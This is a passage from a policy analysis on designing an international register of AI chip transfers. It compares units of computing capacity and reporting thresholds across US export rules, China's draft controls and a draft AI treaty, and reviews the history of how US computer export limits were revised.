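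Even without the agent index, the choice of unit can change how fast shipments appear to grow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. In H100-equivalents, shipments doubled to 2 million, because the average TPU rose from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5.

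### One figure or two

Scher and colleagues argue that operations per second are the most relevant measure of a chip. They acknowledge that high-bandwidth memory and other features also matter, but think they matter less. Their reasoning depends on what the treaty is for. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a limit on operations per second makes a secret run of that size very slow. Sixteen H100s, at half their peak 8-bit speed, would need

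10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

Extra memory would not let those chips finish sooner than their arithmetic performance allows. But the drafters limit an unmonitored cluster's total memory as well as its arithmetic performance, to make it harder to split a large training run among many small groups of chips.

The argument is sound for a treaty about the scale of training, but weaker for a register meant to show who is building up AI capacity of any kind, because much of that capacity is for running models. Training also involves more decoding than it used to. In reinforcement learning, a model generates long answers and is updated based on their scores, and generating the answers is the same memory-bound work as serving customers.

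The number of H100-equivalents assigned to Nvidia's H20 chips depends heavily on which specification is used. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report in which analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024. Those chips are equivalent to 150,000 H100s by 8-bit speed, but to as many as 1.2 million by memory bandwidth. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. China's share would probably be higher if capacity were measured by memory bandwidth.

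The register can avoid this problem by publishing two totals for each country, one for 8-bit operations per second and one for memory bandwidth. For the two imports at the start of this section, readers would then see that the B300s can do 3.4 times as many 8-bit operations per second and that the H20s can read 2.5 times as much data per second. Governments would have no extra work, because the secretariat can calculate both totals from the number of packages of each model. Analysts could use the same counts to calculate total memory capacity.

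With two totals, each government will quote the one that suits it. A combined index like Li's would avoid that, but someone would have to set the weights for arithmetic, memory and the links between chips, and the right weights depend on the task. States that couldn't agree on the weights would probably dispute the totals. SIPRI can publish weighted values for weapons partly because it is a research institute and doesn't need any government's consent. The two totals also leave out the links between chips, so readers would have to look up link speeds in the public list of models.

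The best measure of arithmetic seems to be 8-bit speed. It is close to how people now use the chips, and nearly every recent accelerator has an 8-bit mode. A chip without one can be counted at its 16-bit speed, because it can process 8-bit numbers at least that fast. TPP works well for deciding whether a single chip qualifies, but adding it up across chips would mix the B300's 4-bit speed with the 8-bit or 16-bit speeds of others. A company that trains in 8-bit formats gets no benefit from the B300's extra 4-bit speed.

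### What money measures

Customs officials already record the value of every shipment, so money is the easiest unit to collect. But it is the least reliable guide to computing capacity, because prices per unit of performance vary so much. At Epoch AI's average price for 2024, $100 million bought about 8,200 H20s, or 1,200 H100-equivalents. At $4,000 each, the price You, Somala and Edelman cite from SemiAnalysis, the same sum would have bought 25,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or about 16,500 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on H100s and H200s.

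Amazon and Google design their own chips, so they avoid Nvidia's profit margin. Google still pays a margin to Broadcom, while Amazon's design partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium, according to You and colleagues. When Amazon moves its chips to a data centre it owns abroad, there is no sale, so the company declares whatever value it can justify under the customs valuation rules.

Prices also change over time. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 or H200 at about $30,700 in 2023 and $25,600 in 2025. A country that spent $1 billion on these chips in each of those years would have received about 32,600 in 2023 and 39,100 in 2025. Its imports would look flat in dollars even though the number of chips had grown by a fifth.

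Customs values are still useful for detecting shipments missing from the returns, even when nobody knows which chip models were shipped, but they can't show how much computing power went missing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest $3 billion of chips were smuggled to China through Malaysia. Those could have been about 117,000 H100s and H200s at 2025 prices, or about 70,000 GB300s with the combined 8-bit speed of 176,000 H100s.

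### When the reference chip gets old

Newer chips are already replacing the H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10 per cent. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report by the American think tank Institute for Progress, each generation of chips has been used to train leading models for roughly four years. The first H100s shipped in late 2022, so that period is ending about now.

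The H100's obsolescence won't affect the arithmetic. Engineers still rate cars in horsepower, and a unit defined as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second will mean the same thing after the last H100 is scrapped. The unit is harder to apply to features the H100 lacks. For example, a B300's 4-bit performance has no good H100 equivalent, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode, and future chips may rely on even more unusual formats. Readers will also lose their sense of the unit's size once few of them have used an H100.

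Analysts have begun to switch from the H100 to newer reference chips. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts in GB300-equivalents, but derives the number from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many chips the industry can make. An H100 would count as 0.28 of a GB300 by memory (80 gigabytes against 288) but 0.40 by 8-bit speed. If a register switched to the GB300 and kept the 8-bit basis, it could divide its old totals by 2.5. If it also changed the basis, no single factor would convert them, and the secretariat would have to recalculate each past year's total from the counts of each chip model.

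Naming the unit after the H100 also creates problems. A Chinese official would have to report Huawei's chips to an international body as fractions of an American product that the United States does not allow China to buy freely. AMD might object too, since its chips would be measured against a competitor's. The H100 comes in several versions, and Nvidia controls the data sheet.

A register can avoid all this by defining its unit as 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion) 8-bit operations per second, without naming any product. An H100 is then about 2 units, a B300 5, a TPU7x 4.6, an Ascend 910C 1.6 and an H20 0.3. Epoch AI rightly points out that people find a reference chip much more intuitive than a total in operations per second, so the secretariat could give H100-equivalents in its summaries as long as readers find them helpful. The legal text would not need to mention them. Memory bandwidth already has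 a neutral unit, terabytes per second.

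## Setting the size of transfer or cluster that must be reported

A register needs a minimum size for what governments report, because a single accelerator matters little on its own. Governments can apply the minimum to each shipment, to everything one recipient buys in a year, or to the cluster where the chips end up, and this choice can matter as much as the number itself.

Suppose the reporting minimum is 1,000 H100s, and a company buys 5,000 in one year. Ten shipments of 300 come from one country and five shipments of 400 from another. The company installs 4,400 of the chips in one data centre and 600 in a second.

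| Where the minimum applies | What the importing government reports |
|---|---|
| Each shipment | Nothing |
| Each recipient, over a year | 5,000 |
| Each cluster | 4,400 |

### Shipment, recipient or cluster

A limit per shipment is the easiest for customs officers to apply, because the whole quantity is on one declaration. In the example, it misses all 5,000 chips, although nobody tried to hide them. Suppliers often deliver big orders in batches as they finish the servers.

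A reporting threshold per recipient covers a buyer's whole purchase, but someone has to add up the year's deliveries. It also doesn't show what the buyer does with the chips, so a firm that spreads 5,000 accelerators over fifty offices looks the same as one that puts them all in a single cluster.

A limit per cluster comes closest to what worries governments, because a large training run needs chips that work together. It also catches slow accumulation. A data centre that adds 400 imported chips a year never passes an annual limit of 1,000, but it has 4,000 chips after ten years. The drawback is that a cluster's total includes chips that were there before the year's transfers. If the first data centre in the example already had 10,000 H100s, its cluster now has 14,400, of which only 4,400 belong in this year's import figures.

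A cluster limit is also hard for an exporter to apply, because a cluster depends on how the buyer connects the chips after they arrive. The seller of ten racks knows how the chips inside each rack are connected, but it may not know whether the buyer will link the racks to forty others, split them between two cities or keep five in storage. The buyer can also change its plans a year later.

American officials have tried two ways round this. The first is an export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that the rule requires a licence if a party has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to certain foreign companies. If the use changes after delivery, the duty falls on whoever has the chips by then, even if they took no part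 in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster. The second approach, in a draft from March 2026, would have required buyers who wanted an exemption to run software that stops the chips from joining large clusters, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), which cites Reuters.

A simpler solution is to have the importing government report clusters to the register and the exporting government report only sales, because the importing government can question the data centre's owner and inspect the site.

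### The limits on paper

The lowest limit is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines holding them can exchange more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they run workloads together. Two standard servers with eight H100s each have exactly 16 and fall outside the definition, but adding a third server in the same building brings all three in.

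Clusters of many newer chips reach the memory limit first. Fourteen H20s with 96 gigabytes each have 1,344 gigabytes in total, so they count as a covered cluster, although together they are only about as fast as two H100s. Ten H200s or five B300s also exceed the memory limit, so one ordinary server with eight B300s needs monitoring under the draft.

The November rule sets its limit at 12 million aggregate TPP:

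12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The B300's official TPP is so high that 200 of the chips reach the same limit. The limit covers only the computing that a data centre provides to companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre with 50,000 H100s could apparently rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without exceeding the limit. Morrison Foerster note that the limit applies to a single site or across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

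The rule's terms can be confused with the draft treaty's. Following an executive order, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence", so the rule's "SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI accelerators. The draft treaty uses "artificial superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI capable of destroying humanity.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Bureau never enforced and has now formally rescinded, used two limits. The first exempted purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year from licensing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* cites the White House's estimate that this was roughly 1,700 advanced chips, and explains that the rule measured purchases by computing power because chips differ so much.

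The other limit capped each country outside a group of close allies and a group of embargoed states at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Bureau set up a public dashboard showing each country's cap and the TPP licensed so far, which is probably the closest any government has come to publishing the totals a chip register would contain. But the totals would have had a large gap. According to the Bureau's guidance, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, once a company qualified for a special authorisation, its chips counted against its own allocation instead of the host country's. A country's total could therefore have stayed flat while the largest operators there kept adding chips.

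The March 2026 draft based its review tiers on the number of chips. Purchases of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300s would have had a fairly light review. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips might have needed assurances between governments. If one company owned more than 200,000 in one country, the host government would have had to take part and make matching investments in American AI. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) says that the lowest tier also allowed for other chips of equivalent capacity, and that the government withdrew the draft on 13 March, about a week after the press described it. At a TPP of 60,000 each, 1,000 GB300s have a total TPP of 60 million, equivalent to 3,800 H100s (about 2,500 by 8-bit speed).

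Another American limit applied to clusters directly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total capacity of any cluster in a single data centre with networking above 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order did not specify a number format, so the limit was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit numbers or 51,000 in 8-bit. For B300s the range was proportionally wider, from 40,000 in 16-bit numbers to about 6,700 in 4-bit.

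China's draft controls of October 2026 also have a limit for clusters. The commerce ministry's announcement, 商务部 (2026), lists computing clusters among the fields in which it proposes to control 23 AI technologies. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the limit is 10,000 accelerator cards, with no unit of performance. Ten thousand Huawei Ascend 910Cs equal about 7,900 H100s, while 10,000 Cambricon Siyuan 590s equal only about 2,600. The lack of a performance unit is a little odd, since the same draft uses one for AI models, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations of computation.

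The Chinese limit applies to technology, such as the source code of a cluster's management system or a plan for a complete 10,000-card centre, so it would not produce a count of exported chips. A ministry spokesperson, quoted in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), said that products made with the listed technologies fall outside the controls. Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad would get automatic licences.

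The table puts all these limits in the same units. It converts them by TPP, at 15,824 for each H100.

| Limit | What it applies to | As written | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 2025 | A cluster | Over 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of memory | 253,184 | 16 |
| US rule, November 2026 (in force) | Computing provided to certain foreign companies | Over 12 million TPP | 12 million | 758 |
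| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (rescinded) | One recipient's purchases in a year | 26.9 million TPP | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| US draft, March 2026 (withdrawn), lowest tier | A purchase | 1,000 GB300s | 60 million | 3,800 |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Technology for a cluster | 10,000 cards | 125 million, if Ascend 910Cs | 7,900 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, country cap | A country, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP | 790 million | 50,000 |
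| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | A cluster in one data centre | 10²⁰ operations a second | 0.8 to 1.6 billion | 51,000 to 101,000 |
| US draft, March 2026, middle tier | A company's purchases | 100,000 chips, taken as GB300s | 6 billion | 379,000 |
| US draft, March 2026, top tier | One company's chips in one country | Over 200,000 GB300s | 12 billion | 758,000 |

Another American limit is set as a share of domestic shipments. Under the January 2026 policy on sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), a company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. If Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. This limit moves with the company's US shipments, but outsiders can't apply it without the company's sales figures.

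### Why the limits are so far apart

The November rule's limit is 47 times the draft treaty's, although both are meant to prevent certain training runs. The difference comes from what each is trying to stop. The treaty bans training above 10²⁴ operations everywhere, so it has to watch any group of chips that could get there in a reasonable time. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at half their peak 8-bit speed. At the same efficiency, 758 H100s would need

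10²⁴ ÷ (758 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 1.33 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 15 days.

A limit of 758 chips would be useless for the treaty. The Bureau wants to keep certain foreign companies from using rented American chips to train or run advanced models, and 758 chips would need more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A limit of 16 would have required licences for many small customers who could not train such a model.

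Scher and colleagues had other reasons for choosing 16. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so few individuals own that many, and nobody would exceed the limit by accident with old games consoles. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They concede that a limit of 16 will be a challenge to enforce and that it may have to be lowered to 8. Alternatively, they suggest starting with centres of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and going down to 10,000 in the next thirty, although this would give governments more time to hide the smaller centres.

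The other limits were set for different purposes. The Diffusion Rule's exemption kept small buyers out of a worldwide licensing system. The 2023 order was meant to find the few largest clusters in one country, and the top tier of the March draft marked the point at which a sale became a matter for diplomatic negotiation. A limit of 200,000 chips makes sense for deciding which sales to negotiate, but a register that used it would miss almost every sale.

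There is no reason to copy any of these numbers in a register, and one that shows national totals doesn't have to include every group of 17 chips.

### What a lower limit adds

This table lists invented buyers in one importing country, with their purchases in H100s. The last two columns of each row show the result if the government sets its annual limit per recipient just low enough to include buyers of the size in that row.

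| Purchase per buyer | Number of buyers | Total bought | Reports due | Share of capacity reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 2 | 120,000 | 2 | 66% |
| 5,000 | 6 | 30,000 | 8 | 82% |
| 800 | 20 | 16,000 | 28 | 91% |
| 60 | 120 | 7,200 | 148 | 95% |
| 8 | 800 | 6,400 | 948 | 98% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,948 | 100% |

With a threshold of 500, the government collects 28 reports and covers 91 per cent of the capacity. If it lowers the threshold to 50, it needs five times as many reports to cover another four percentage points. With no threshold, it has to deal with 3,948 buyers, most of whom bought a single chip.

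Real buyers won't fall into such neat groups, but the market is lopsided in the same way. A few cloud companies buy accelerators by the tens of thousands, while universities and small firms buy a server or two. "Reports" here means the reports companies send to their own government, not the lines in that government's return to the register.

A reasonable limit for a register seems to be 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second per recipient per year, which is about 500 H100s or 200 B300s. This equals 1,000 of the product-neutral units of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and at 8 million TPP it is somewhat below the November rule's limit. If the limit counted only speed, however, a company could buy about 3,400 H20s a year without a report. It is therefore worth adding a second limit, as the draft treaty does, so that reaching either one requires a report. The treaty uses memory capacity, but memory bandwidth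 would match the register's second published total. The bandwidth limit would be about 1,700 terabytes a second, which is the total for 500 H100s or 425 H20s.

With a limit per recipient, importers' and exporters' returns can disagree when a company buys from two countries. If it buys 300 H100s from each, the importing government sees 600 and reports them, while each exporting government sees 300 and reports nothing. The simplest remedy is to set no minimum for first exports, meaning those from the country that packaged the chips. Few countries package accelerators, and the manufacturers already know how many they sell. Importing and re-exporting governments would still apply the limit. The first exporters' returns would then also cover the small purchases that importers leave out, and a country whose companies each bought less than the limit could send a nil return.

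### Splitting purchases and adding them up again

Buyers can avoid a reporting threshold by dividing a purchase. If the threshold is 500 chips per shipment, a buyer can receive 5,000 H100s in eleven deliveries of about 455 without any being reported. If the threshold applies to each recipient's annual total, the same buyer needs eleven companies. That takes more effort but is still possible, since Huawei allegedly obtained its dies from TSMC through shell companies.

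The usual defence is to count related purchases together. The November rule takes into account where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and a register could similarly add up the purchases of all companies under one parent. This would catch purchases split among subsidiaries, but not purchases split among eleven shell companies with different owners on paper. Adding up all deliveries to the same address would catch some of the shell companies. It would also catch a building in which ten owners each have 400 chips and rent them all to one customer.

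Counting by calendar year leaves another gap, because a company can buy 450 chips in December and 450 in January without reaching the limit in either year. Governments could close most of this gap by applying the limit to any twelve consecutive months. They would still report qualifying purchases in the returns for the years in which the chips arrived, so the annual totals would not change.

Whether a cluster must be reported can depend on whether its sites are counted together. Suppose a company has four data centres with 300 H100s each, all serving Chinese customers. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, well under the November limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 19 million and the limit applies. The 2023 executive order would not have combined them, because it counted only machines in a single data centre. Two neighbouring buildings with 45,000 H100s each would both have fallen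 below its threshold under either number format. The draft treaty would cover each of the company's four sites separately, because each has far more than 16 H100s.

The phrase "linked data centers" is broad. Large cloud companies routinely balance workloads and copy data among many of their sites, so a strict official might treat a company's data centres on three continents as one. Morrison Foerster list the aggregation rules among the points companies should consider commenting on. They also advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves the affected customers from the rest, which suggests that the limit will influence how companies arrange their networks.

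A numerical test such as 25 gigabits a second leaves less room for argument. But the owner can change a link's speed after an inspection, and training methods that exchange data less often can work over slower connections. The treaty therefore also forbids governments to break up or reassign chips to avoid the definition, and it forbids moving unmonitored chips between sites to defeat monitoring. Governments must also make reasonable efforts to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case private buyers assemble a large cluster from loose chips.

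Aggregating by company and country can miss large projects that are spread over several countries. For comparison with the March draft, TrendForce mentions the British company Nscale, which plans to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GPUs at four sites in the United States and Europe. The draft's top tier counted one company's chips in one country, so a project of that size spread over several countries would not have reached the tier in any of them.

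For most buyers, setting up shell companies to stay out of the register would cost more than filling in a form. The exception is a buyer, perhaps a government, that wants to keep a build-up secret, and it would probably also lie about the links between its data centres.

### Electrical power as a measure of size

Some proposals measure a data centre by its electricity supply instead of its chips. The data-centre registry that Scher and Thiergart sketched would start at one megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s by their estimate. Power use is hard to hide because a large site needs a substation and heavy cooling equipment, and the electricity company knows roughly how much the site uses. Power draw is one reason Scher and colleagues expect the largest sites to be easy to find.

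The number of chips a megawatt can power depends on the hardware and on what else the megawatt has to power. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a server with eight of them can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If cooling and other overheads add 20 per cent, a megawatt supports about 650 H100s.

| System | Power per system | Accelerators per megawatt | H100-equivalents per megawatt (8-bit speed) |
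|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s | 10.2 kW | 650 | 650 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 (72 packages) | About 140 kW | 430 | 1,100 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (384 Ascend 910Cs) | About 560 kW | 570 | 450 |

Of two countries with 100 megawatts each, one could have 45,000 H100-equivalents and the other 110,000. A fixed power limit also allows more computing with each generation of more efficient chips.

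A site's power use is weak evidence of what the site is for, because web hosting and cryptocurrency mining also use a lot of power. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that proposed North American grid-reliability standards treat data centres, AI facilities and cryptocurrency operations together. That is sensible for a grid operator, who cares about the size of the load, but a chip register would have to separate the AI sites from the others.

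Power consumption does not help detect the smallest clusters, because sixteen H100s draw about 25 kilowatts with cooling, less than a typical fast charger for electric cars.

Power draw cannot serve as the reporting threshold for a transfer either, because accelerators draw no power while they are being shipped. It is most useful for checking what the importing government has reported. If a country has reported 5,000 H100s in total and a new AI data centre there draws 60 megawatts, enough to run about 39,000, other governments have good reason to ask what else the data centre contains.

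## Revising thresholds as chips improve

A fixed limit in operations per second covers more ordinary hardware every year. Governments have already faced this problem with computer exports. Since the early 1990s the United States has required licences to export computers above a numerical limit. It has raised that limit at least ten times and changed the unit once.

### Two ratings for computers

From 1991 to 2006 the unit was composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The full method is in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the agency now called the Bureau of Industry and Security. An exporter took the speed of each processor and multiplied it by a factor for word length, the number of bits in each value:

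L = 1/3 + bits ÷ 96

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit one as two-thirds and a 16-bit one as half. The exporter then added the processors together, with a discount that depended on how many there were and how fast their links were. For 100 identical processors of 100 MTOPS each, with separate memories and fast links, the sum was

100 + 31 × 75 + 32 × 60 + 36 × 45 = 5,965 MTOPS

and not 10,000.

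Over time, composite theoretical performance (CTP) stopped ranking machines correctly. Makers of cheap processors added multimedia instructions that did several short operations at once. CTP counted a 16-bit operation as half a 64-bit operation, so a processor that did four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation got twice its 64-bit score, although it was no faster at scientific work. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that short operations overstated the scientific capability of such systems by up to a factor of two. CTP therefore rated ordinary machines too close to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and mattered more for national security. The Bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) adds that CTP had become hard to calculate and sometimes required proprietary details of a computer's design.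 Even with those details, experts struggled to agree on the result.

The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications of numbers with at least 64 bits:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

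One of the guide's examples is a Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 ordinary AMD processors. Each does 0.0052 trillion operations a second, so the machine's APP is 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4,096, or about 6.4 WT. If a buyer put the same processors into four-processor servers and connected them by Ethernet, the APP would be 0.00624 WT, because the rule doesn't add together servers on standard networks. The two scores differ by a factor of 1,024. The government chose this rule deliberately, because it wanted to control specially built supercomputers and had largely given up on controlling clusters of cheap servers. A chip register could not use the same rule, because it has to capture chips that are useful in bulk.

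APP would also rank AI chips badly. A processor without 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is in the formats that AI models use. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, and the newer B300 at about 1.3 trillion. If both chips had the same weighting factor, the H100 would score about fifty times as high, even though the B300 is 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic.

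According to the guide, a rating for export control must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and able to produce a single number. Total processing performance (TPP) meets all four conditions. It also avoids CTP's bias towards short operations, because four 16-bit operations count the same as one 64-bit operation. But CTP also worked well until hardware changed in ways its formula handled badly, and the B300's outsized 4-bit score may be an early sign of the same problem with TPP. Officials were slow to act on the warnings about CTP. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes a study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments that judged MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995, more than ten years before it was replaced. A register's founding text should therefore include procedures for replacing the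 metric and for changing the threshold.

### How the computer limits rose

The table combines figures from the 1994 rule, McLoughlin and Fergusson's history for Congress and the 2006 rule. The limits shown from 1996 onward applied to a middle group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Date | Limit | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Definition of a supercomputer |
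| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military users) | Exports to the middle group |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military users) | Exports to the middle group |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian users | Exports to the middle group |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 MTOPS for all users | Exports to the middle group |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Exports to the middle group |
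| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 MTOPS | Exports to the middle group |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | Exports to the middle group |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in the ten years to 2002, equivalent to doubling about once a year. But the increases were very unevenly spaced, with one change in the three and a half years after January 1996 and four in the next two and a half.

Officials mostly based new limits on which computers were becoming widely available. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the government set one limit at 28,000 MTOPS, slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS rating of eight-processor computers it expected to be widely available in early 2001. The law also required the President to consider every military use of computers up to the new limit. The President's report mentioned 22 applications, while an earlier study for the Defense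 and Commerce departments had identified 172. The limit of 190,000 MTOPS reportedly matched a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for this limit also focused on availability, and called for more thorough analysis.

Raising the limit as computers improved made sense. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the 1,500 MTOPS that defined a supercomputer in 1994. If the limit had stayed there, exporters would have needed licences for ordinary office machines. But GAO also found that people had built clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine, from readily available parts that needed no licence.

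Even agreed increases took a long time to take effect. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed in December 2009 to raise the APP limit. The United States left this change out of the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) because the President first had to send Congress a report justifying it. The Bureau of Industry and Security dates that report 7 February 2011, and the new limit took effect on 24 June, eighteen months after the agreement. Chips improving by 40 per cent a year would get about two-thirds faster in that time. Further increases came in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

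Some limits hardly changed. In 2006 an anti-terrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. Officials had also "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS figure elsewhere in the regulations while raising the main limit several times. A register should keep all its numbers in one schedule, each with a date for its next review.

The change of unit in 2006 also hid a large increase in the limit, because readers could not tell from "190,000" and "0.75" alone that it had gone up. By the guide's figures, 32 Itanium 2 processors have a combined APP of 0.0614 WT, so the new limit of 0.75 WT was about twelve times the rating of a server like the one behind the 2002 limit. The processors had become faster since 2002, so the real increase was probably larger. To avoid this problem, a register could first convert the old limit into the new unit, then decide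 separately whether to change it.

### Four ways to revise a limit

The simplest method is a fixed number that governments change by negotiation. Everyone knows the limit in advance, and no state has to accept a change it opposes. But negotiation is slow, even with very few parties. In 1994 the United States wanted a supercomputer limit of 2,000 MTOPS, but its only partner in that agreement, Japan, would go no higher than 1,500. Limits in the UN arms register, where many more states must agree, also change slowly.

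A number indexed to a growth rate needs no meetings. Governments agree once on a starting limit and a yearly rate, and the limit in year n is

starting limit × (1 + rate)ⁿ

If a formula raises the threshold automatically, companies can plan for the increases, and no government has to ask for one that critics might describe as a concession. But the negotiators have to guess how fast chips will improve. The computer limits doubled each year on average over a decade, and a formula based on that rate would soon have set the threshold far too high for AI chips.

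A third possibility is to set the limit relative to other products, for example at a tenth of the TPP of the best chip on sale. With the H100 as the best chip, the limit would have been 1,582, and with the B300 it would be 6,000. The result depends heavily on what counts as a chip. By Cerebras' figures, one of its wafer-sized processors does as much computing as 56 B300s, so a limit based on that processor would equal 5.6 B300s, and no Nvidia chip would reach it. A single product launch could also immediately change every government's reporting duties.

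Thresholds can instead be set by comparison with what one state can make. The limit of 0.75 WT reflected this idea, because American officials considered the clusters that China had built from commodity parts. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a more systematic version in a letter to the Commerce Department. Under its "rolling technical threshold", American companies could sell China chips no more than slightly better than the best one China produces at "a commercially relevant scale". The department would set the threshold in four metrics (TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth), using a yearly assessment by the intelligence agencies. The committee objected to limits defined by American products, such as the fourth-best American chip, because these rise as American chips improve, regardless of what China can make.

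This approach fits a licensing policy much better than a register. Other governments could not check an American intelligence assessment, and China would be unlikely to join a register whose scope depended on China's own technical level. A limit set at the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 910C, about 12,480, would also leave out too much, including both the A100 and the H20. The letter cites a forecast that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 but doesn't specify how many count as commercial scale, so two analysts with the same production figures could set different limits.

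The last method is to delegate the decision to a technical body. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the body's Director-General can immediately change the limits on training runs and cluster size if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either country can veto the change. The Director-General can propose changes to technical definitions, such as the meaning of an H100-equivalent, but not make them. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses that need further study, which is a good reason to make them easy to correct.

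Thirty days makes sense for a treaty that tries to stop dangerous training runs but would be awkward for an annual register, because a limit that changed in June and changed back in July would apply to one month of the year's trade. The register's secretariat could instead propose a new limit each autumn, to take effect in January unless, say, a third of the members objected. Governments would probably accept this more readily if changing the limit by more than a factor of two required a vote.

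### Six years with a fixed limit and with an index

Suppose a register starts with a qualifying threshold of 4,800 TPP, and every type of chip gets 40 per cent faster each year. This is close to the actual trend from the H100 in 2022 to the B300 in 2025, when 16-bit speed rose by 36 per cent a year. After six years, a new chip is about 7.5 times (1.4⁶) as fast as its equivalent at the start, and a threshold indexed at the same rate has risen to about 36,100 TPP.

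| Hardware on sale in year six | TPP | Fixed limit of 4,800 | Indexed limit of 36,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor to the B300 | 452,000 | Covered | Covered |
| Successor to the RTX 4090 (top gaming card) | 39,800 | Covered | Covered |
| Successor to the RTX 4070 (mid-range gaming card) | 14,100 | Covered | Not covered |
| Successor to a basic "Copilot+" laptop | 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered |
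| Used B300 | 60,000 | Covered | Covered |
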